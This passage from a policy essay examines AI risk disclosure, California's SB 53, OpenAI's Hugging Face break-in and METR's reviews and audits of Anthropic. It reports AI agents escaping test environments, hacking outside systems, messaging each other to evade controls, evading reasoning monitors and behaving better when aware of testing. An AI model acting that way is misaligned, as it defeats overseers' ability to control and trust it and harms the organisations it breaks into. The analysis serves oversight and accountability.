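The mine study shows that information can be public for a decade without reaching the people who could use it. AI risk reports resemble the mine regulator's website. Anyone can download Anthropic's August 2026 edition, but it is long and technical, and only a few specialists like Mowshowitz read it closely. These specialists may still have some influence through journalists, lawmakers and the company's own staff. The mine owners' investors had more direct power, because they could sell their shares.

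Ordinary customers have little reason to act on verdicts about catastrophic risk. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects herself, but someone who avoids a chatbot because it might help terrorists make a weapon gains almost no protection, since the weapon would threaten everyone whether or not they used the chatbot. Fracking is a closer parallel, because the people at risk were not the drillers' customers and could still protest or demand a ban. But they could see which wells were near their homes and who operated them. Catastrophic AI risk isn't concentrated in any one place, so no particular community has a reason to organise.

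Customers have a much better reason to care about everyday harms. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager could use a comparison of how often different products encourage self-harm. Companies leave these everyday harms out of their main verdicts.

System cards also usually come out too late to affect the release, although businesses can still use them to decide whether to buy. The cards don't appear where most people choose a chatbot.

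Even a determined reader can't rank the companies, because Anthropic's "low" and OpenAI's "High" measure different things and neither company publishes a way to convert between them. Mine safety records are easier to compare because one regulator inspects every American mine under the same law, so a serious violation means roughly the same thing everywhere. A one-word risk rating is as easy to read as a restaurant grade, but AI companies assign their own ratings, which restaurants can't do.

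The organisations that improved also gave up little to do so. Mine owners lost about 0.9% of revenue, and the fracking companies kept up production at their wells. Disclosure could plausibly push AI companies into fairly inexpensive measures too, such as checking that their filters are running and tightening access for contractors. Holding back a leading model for a year would be a much greater sacrifice, and none of these studies found that disclosure led to one of that size.

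AI companies can do what the hospitals did by choosing which models to assess, which tests to report and how hard to try to make a model perform dangerous tasks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, for example, did not cover the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A threshold can also create a false improvement, as it did for the factories. When Anthropic raised its threshold for automated research, its models were further below it but no less capable.

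Mine owners gained nothing by staying quiet, because the regulator already held every mine's record. But when disclosure is voluntary, if customers and lawmakers punish the AI companies that admit to failures, other companies will learn to disclose less.

### Outcomes and forecasts

Most of these policies made organisations publish facts about the past, such as violations, inspection results or deaths. An AI company's assessment of catastrophic risk is a forecast that later events can rarely prove wrong.

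A mine with 1,000 workers and an average safety record would have about 14 or 15 serious injuries a year. If its true rate doubled, the injury count would probably show the increase within a year. By contrast, if an AI company estimates a 0.2% yearly chance that its models cause a catastrophe but the real figure is ten times higher, it still has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 98% if the estimate is right. So a decade without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone tell whether the estimate was right.

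Forecasts are also easier to improve without reducing the actual risk. A mine owner who wants a better safety record has to prevent accidents or hide them, and hiding them is a crime. An AI company can lower its estimated risk by changing an assumption, and it may sincerely believe the new one.

The fracking rules are a partial exception, because drillers disclosed what they were doing rather than how much they polluted. Those disclosures may have worked because other people could test the water. Outsiders can check very little of what happens inside an AI company, although the UK's AI Security Institute can test a model and METR has sometimes seen internal evidence.

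AI companies have records that resemble a mine's violations. They know, or could find out, how many days a filter was off, how many agents broke out of a test and how long staff took to notice. The mine law worked mainly by publicising violations, yet injuries also fell. This suggests that publicising safeguard failures at AI companies could reduce a harm that is too rare to count.

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed several failures of this kind, but mostly one at a time and after something went wrong. Mine owners, by contrast, must report every quarter and can't omit a serious violation on the grounds that investors wouldn't care about it.

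Expectations should be modest even for a rule like that. The mine and fracking results each come from one group of researchers, and two of the three people who wrote the national water study also wrote the Massachusetts one. No one published a re-analysis of the food-poisoning result for more than 15 years. If regular disclosure cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by the same proportion as it cut mining injuries, a 1% yearly chance would fall to 0.87%.

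## Laws that require companies to publish and follow their assessments

Recent AI laws let companies write most of their own rules for dangerous models but require them to publish and follow those rules. American mine owners, by contrast, had to report violations of safety standards written by the government. Under the AI laws, legislators can stop a company from breaking its published rules even if they don't know which tests or filters work best.

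Laws that require companies to publish and follow their risk assessments work only if they punish a company that breaks its own rules or misstates the risk, and if someone compares what the company says with what it does. Officials, journalists, watchdog groups and the company's own staff can all make that comparison. Bommasani and colleagues called this approach "trust but verify". Ziosi (2026) adds in *Trust but Verify* that California's version should also generate evidence about AI risks to inform later laws.

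### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to, and that had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, these companies must:

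- write, publish and comply with a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with the reasons for it
- publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new model, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part (a system card can serve for this)
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, which stay confidential
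- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with the framework

The law calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition therefore excludes harm that a chatbot does to many users in separate incidents.

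A framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. The law sets no minimum for any of them, so a company that commits to little can easily comply. A company can also raise a threshold just before a model crosses it, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification by the deadline.

The ban on misleading statements covers anything a company says about catastrophic risk, including claims it had no duty to make. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For example, Anthropic assumed in its February conclusion about known weapons that its biological filters were running, but they were off on its contractors' platforms. Nothing suggests that the company was lying, so a court would probably have to decide whether it was reasonable not to have checked.

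The same platforms show a gap in the duty to publish, which begins when a company "deploys" a model. The definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to third parties mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it, so a company could apparently give 50,000 contractors access to a new model before publishing anything about it.

The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Such a company could easily lose more by delaying an important release for a week to keep a promise than by paying the fine. Bad publicity and a long lawsuit may deter it more than the fine does.

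Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company has kept its promises. Employees may often be the only people who know that a published safeguard doesn't exist, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law protects whistleblowers.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident, and OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face fits none of them clearly:

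| Kind of incident | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's underlying files without permission, causing death or injury | No reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No sign of harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Lost control, but no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

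The fourth kind comes closest, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so the exclusion might not apply. But the agents mostly evaded OpenAI's controls by finding technical flaws and passing each other messages, which isn't obviously deception. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), Politico reported that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules.

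OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the hack a mistake. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported when the bill became law that legislators had weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry.

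OpenAI's proposed definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and Claude's break-ins at other organisations. It would apparently exclude the earlier near miss in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own services, although that was the more useful warning. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger rules on internal security.

Even a duty to report the near miss might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, a day after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives companies with poor monitoring more time to report. Anthropic took about three months to notice one of Claude's break-ins, and under this rule the 15 days would have started only then.

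### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The best test of SB 53 so far concerns OpenAI's recent system cards, which left out the risk tiers for loss of control and other dangers. The framework OpenAI issued in May to comply with the law describes tiers numbered one to three. Forlini reports that in September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times since May, with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

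Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that companies may choose their own rules but must then follow them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had described the two documents in much the same way in May, before the allegation.

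OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is worded more loosely than the allegation implies. The company says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reports, but doesn't expressly promise to publish the tiers. It sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

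But SB 53 separately requires OpenAI to publish a summary of each assessment it carries out under the framework, including the results. If OpenAI assessed these models for loss of control, it had to publish the result in some form. Otherwise, it would have to explain why an assessment was not appropriate or practicable for Astra, which it released less than two months after its own agents escaped from a test. The framework also says that OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control.

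Readers probably lost little information from the missing tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The second and third tiers closely match the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework, so readers could learn roughly the same thing from Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity as from a Tier 3 rating. They have no such substitute for the loss of control tiers, because the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for a model that evades human control. It does cover AI self-improvement, which overlaps with loss of control.

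A loss-of-control tier for Astra would have been informative. Tier 2 describes a model that performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded such monitors in OpenAI's own tests. The Astra documents included much of this evidence, but no judgment on whether the evasion was reliable enough for Tier 2. Such a judgment might not have changed the release, because the framework doesn't tie specific safeguards to each tier.

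The two sides had already had a similar argument in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the wording of its policy was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report.

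In both disputes, OpenAI wrote the rule and then gave an interpretation under which it had complied. A company can reduce its legal risk by writing a vague framework, and SB 53 does little to prevent this. Ziosi says how detailed frameworks should be is one of the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

No California official appears to have acted specifically on the missing tiers. But the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

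The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its first page the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. So a company's published assurances can have legal consequences even where SB 53 doesn't apply. The unfair competition law also lets the state sue over conduct that another statute forbids, so the state could still rely on SB 53 in this case.

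According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI's publications apparently had not disclosed this. It is hard to judge how alarming that number is without knowing what counted as losing control or how many tests were run. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

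No court has ruled on any of this yet. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta wants money and a court order to stop the risky testing. If he wins, other companies may test more carefully, but they may also publish fewer assurances and keep fewer records of what went wrong.

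### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches, according to Ziosi. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that legislators in both states were considering bills that combined published safety protocols with annual outside audits. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to her announcement, the law sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's, imposes higher penalties for repeated violations, and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. It takes effect in January 2027.

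The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law because its threshold is a tenth as high. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Most of the leading American developers have signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused.

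| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

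For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for one violation.

The Code also sets a standard for the frameworks themselves. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, meaning one that "goes beyond best practice" (Code quoted in METR, 2025). A company that perfectly followed a weak framework could therefore fall short of the Code, though it would probably comply with California's law.

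Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission and publish summaries only where necessary. The Commission may therefore learn more than Californians do under SB 53, while the public learns less. OpenAI says it will revise its report on a model covered by the EU rules if new evidence, such as a serious incident, undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. SB 53, by contrast, requires a new report only when a company releases a new or substantially modified model.

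On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after they had disclosed that their agents broke out of tests and hacked other systems.

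The Commission may run into the same difficulty as California, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. That argument looks stronger for the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents and which OpenAI had already released in preview.

### Europe's rules for large online platforms

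The EU has a few years' experience of making technology companies assess their own risks. Its Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess the risks their services pose, for example to children, elections and public health, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for an outside audit and publish the results. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

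The first companies had to finish their assessments by the end of August 2023, but the public didn't see them until November 2024. By then the platforms had changed, and the companies had finished another round of assessments.

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of digital rights organisations, analysed the first reports in March 2025. It found that companies wrote mostly about harmful posts and how they moderated them, and much less about how their own designs, such as recommendation algorithms, might cause harm. It also found that the companies gave little data to show that their safeguards worked. The coalition campaigns for stricter rules, so it had reason to be critical, but readers can check the reports for such data themselves.

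Unlike the coalition, the Commission can investigate whether an assessment is true. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had based its assessment on general industry information instead of details of its own marketplace. Investigators posing as customers had found that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal goods, including baby toys. For AI, officials could similarly test a model's filters themselves and compare the results with the company's report.

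The TikTok Lite case is the best evidence that a duty to assess can change a product. In spring 2024 TikTok launched this version of its app in France and Spain, where users could earn points for watching videos and inviting friends, then exchange them for vouchers. The law requires platforms to assess a feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a critical effect on the risks the law covers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not done so, although the rewards might be addictive, especially for children.

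The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April 2024 and threatened to suspend TikTok's rewards programme. TikTok voluntarily suspended the programme two days later, and in August it made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. The missing risk assessment gave officials a reason to step in within weeks of the launch. They didn't have to prove that the rewards had harmed anyone, and it is much easier to establish that an assessment is missing than that users are addicted.

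TikTok gave up relatively little, because it had launched the programme in only two of the 27 member states and its main app was unaffected. An AI company would resist much harder if it had to withdraw its leading model. The Commission could credibly threaten to stop the programme, whereas SB 53 relies mainly on fines. If TikTok had written a superficial assessment beforehand, the Commission would have had to argue about its quality, and the case would probably have taken longer.

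### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City had a much less encouraging experience with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results. The central measure is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

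If a program selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the program. A poor result might still help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, which gives employers a reason not to publish.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 (under 5%) had posted an audit. The law covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies. So when an employer has posted nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law, uses no such software, or has decided that its software doesn't qualify.

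City officials did little to check whether companies complied. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years, perhaps because applicants rarely know what software rejected them. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

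A missing document is easier to notice under SB 53 because the law covers only a handful of well-known companies. The Midas Project published its allegation about Astra less than two weeks after the model's release. But it could check only whether OpenAI had published a tier. To check whether the tier was correct, it would have needed access to the model and OpenAI's test results, which the law doesn't give it. SB 53 requires only a summary of each assessment and its results, and doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be.

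## Outside review and audit

Most outsiders, such as the Midas Project, can't see the private test results and records behind a company's conclusions about risk, but a few organisations can now see some of them.

Outside organisations mostly carry out reviews, in which they assess a company's own risk argument on terms agreed with the company. An audit is stricter because the auditor checks the company's claims and practices against a stated standard. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the most detailed public examples, and METR doesn't call them audits. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it explained that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

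### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how METR assessed that conclusion and on what terms.

The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement to the report and a chat channel with its staff. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two finished versions, one based on the report as it stood and the other on the report with some corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

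The supplement included an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also used material from an earlier review. For that review, Anthropic had shown METR five redacted passages and answered more than two dozen of its questions. During the correspondence, Anthropic added benchmark results and examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes.

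Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields, and concluded that the risk was very low in all of them. Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of the company's tests of independent work, so these tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. The argument therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

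The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR found several problems:

- The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at one in a thousand.
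- Five of the 16 at first chose a different answer. Anthropic sent direct messages to people whose answers implied more risk, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and no sign of strong pressure, but thought employees might find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation.
- One of those five never did give the low-risk answer. As METR put it in its original version, Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one.
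- The survey's title named the threshold, and a heading asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards a reassuring answer.
- People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when their tasks had actually taken 19% longer.

METR also objected to the reasoning. A model that can't replace a researcher could still speed up AI progress dangerously, for example by doing all the programming and running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before, say, research on biological weapons.

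METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 helped persuade it, as did the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field. METR said that with only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed and would have asked the company for much more information.

So METR thought Anthropic had reached the right conclusion from inadequate evidence. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR didn't exist when Anthropic published its conclusion, and evidence from months of public use is never available when a company first decides whether to release a model.

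METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections, stating that one respondent had never answered the question and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey had asked about. METR also recommended a larger, more neutrally worded survey with an option such as "<1% chance". It suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power.

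By the time METR finished reviewing the February argument, Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Neither the argument nor the review covered that model.

### Whether reviews have changed a verdict

METR had also agreed with Anthropic's verdicts in two earlier reviews. It had more access for the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), than for the review of the February report. METR interviewed key employees, read the unredacted report and saw a draft critique by an internal team. It asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions its judgment depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

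An early version of the pilot review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, because Anthropic had improved its report before publication by addressing many of the original problems. But METR had to take many of the company's statements on trust, and a developer trying to deceive it could probably have succeeded.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak. It worried that the model behaved better in tests because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

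METR's suspicion was right. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test, though neither Anthropic nor METR knew this yet. METR also said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but that record didn't cover Anthropic's own tests.

In the fourth review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July 2026, but disagreed about whether the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR could compare the public and private versions of the August risk report, which gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under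 two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The measurements are too imprecise to show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

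This is the best public evidence that a reviewer can tell readers something they couldn't learn from the company's publication alone. Only someone with the private version could see that Anthropic's published sentence sounded more certain than the company was.

The four reviews led to clearer wording and better-supported arguments, but as far as outsiders can tell, none changed a verdict. Anthropic raised its verdict on automated research from "very low" to "low" between February and August. METR's criticisms may have contributed, but Anthropic's models also became much more capable in those months. METR agreed with all four verdicts, so it is still unclear what Anthropic would do if a reviewer disagreed with one.

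The reviews also came late. METR published the fourth on 5 November, twelve weeks after the August report and two months after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The review may have had more influence on outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's accompanying study of Anthropic's rate of progress led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He had not expected them to be surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same.

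Outsiders have had clearer success in finding specific faults. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal AI agents, and METR reports that the attacks uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

METR can look for such problems more freely when it isn't limited to reviewing a company's own argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR did its own assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies let METR test internal models and read those models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control.

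### Four levels of assurance

METR's reviews differ in how much METR saw and how much it took on trust, and readers can easily miss these differences when each review ends in agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences explicit. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company and rely less on its word.

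| Level | What an auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly how a particular AI system behaves, assuming that much of what the company says is true | Yes. This was the best existing practice in January 2026 |
| 2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
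| 3 | The same, across the full range of the company's systems and processes, with few assumptions taken on trust | No |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second for the companies closest to the state of the art. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 probably came close to the second level in its access but covered only one kind of risk.

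Level 4 is mainly about deception, but relying less on a company's statements is useful even if the company is honest. The worst errors in Anthropic's published assessments seem to have been honest mistakes. The company believed that its biological filters were running everywhere, and a reviewer who accepted that statement would have made the same mistake.

Brundage and colleagues don't think publishing more would be enough. Companies have good reason to keep some safety details confidential, and many of the others are hard to interpret without expertise. Published test results rarely include the exact test conditions, and readers can't see whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues also point to other industries where companies checked their own work badly.

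Many of these authors have a professional interest in auditing. Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes it, and several others work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR. Their point about confidential evidence still holds, as the two versions of the August report show. They also predict that audits would make AI safer, but so far little evidence from AI supports this.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, and to cover harms such as addiction and self-harm. A company-wide audit would have been more likely to find the contractors' platforms than METR's review of one section. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and findings to lapse once those assumptions no longer hold, since a company can change its models or filters within days.

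### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

An auditor with full access may still decide to go easy on a client. Suppose one has found something damaging. It has a financial reason to soften its report if

q × V > r × L

where q is the chance that an honest report would lose it the client, V is the value of that client's future business, r is the chance that someone would expose a softened report, and L is what exposure would cost the auditor. Suppose, with invented figures, that honesty brings a 50% chance of losing $2 million of business, an expected loss of $1 million. If exposure would cost $20 million but has only a 2% chance of happening, the expected cost of softening the report is $400,000, so softening it pays. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% would increase that cost to $4 million, and honesty would then be cheaper.

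Companies currently have a lot of control over these terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could also make that choice. It had the authority to request an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so, and thinks it should next time.

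METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the autumn assessment. Anthropic could still deny it the access it needs for this kind of review. But METR also depends heavily on its reputation, which would suffer badly if it were caught softening a report.

Accenture, a consulting firm, is in a more awkward position. In September 2026 Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator, an outside organisation whose staff work inside the company. Accenture will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test the safeguards. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an alarming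 finding could reflect badly on a product its own staff rely on.

Anthropic admits that this is not ideal. It said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or government, but that neither exists yet. A month later, it wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Europe's Digital Services Act has the same weakness, because online platforms pay for their own audits.

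Companies and evaluators have argued most over publication. During the review of the February report, Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. It did neither, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

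Reuters reported on 13 October, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been asking for much more control in private. Two of those people said the companies still wanted strict control as late as 5 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

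Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by newer firms while they learn how its models work. That may be reasonable at first, but new firms also have the most to lose by offending the company. OpenAI denied seeking a right to approve entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose that it made large cuts.

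Both companies worry that embedded evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators as they work, which could make employees less willing to speak openly to them. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but would also make each evaluation team dependent on a single company, so losing that company would hurt the team more.

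Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require redactions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit specialising in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

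Three weeks later, METR published the first major result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It drew on eleven weeks of work inside the company by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews. By comparison, the investigators who examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in had six days on OpenAI's premises.

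METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

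Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR has less reason to be reassuring, and its conclusion was less reassuring than Anthropic's in August. But nobody else can check METR's reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The conflict between disclosure and commercial secrecy is probably greatest for automated research, because the figures that show how fast a company is progressing are also the ones its rivals most want. In the 2025 pilot, which covered a different risk, METR found Anthropic's redactions small and justified.

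OpenAI has announced plans to let outside groups test its models during training. These groups could find a problem before release, when it is easier to fix, but OpenAI would have to let them report it.

### An experiment with factory auditors

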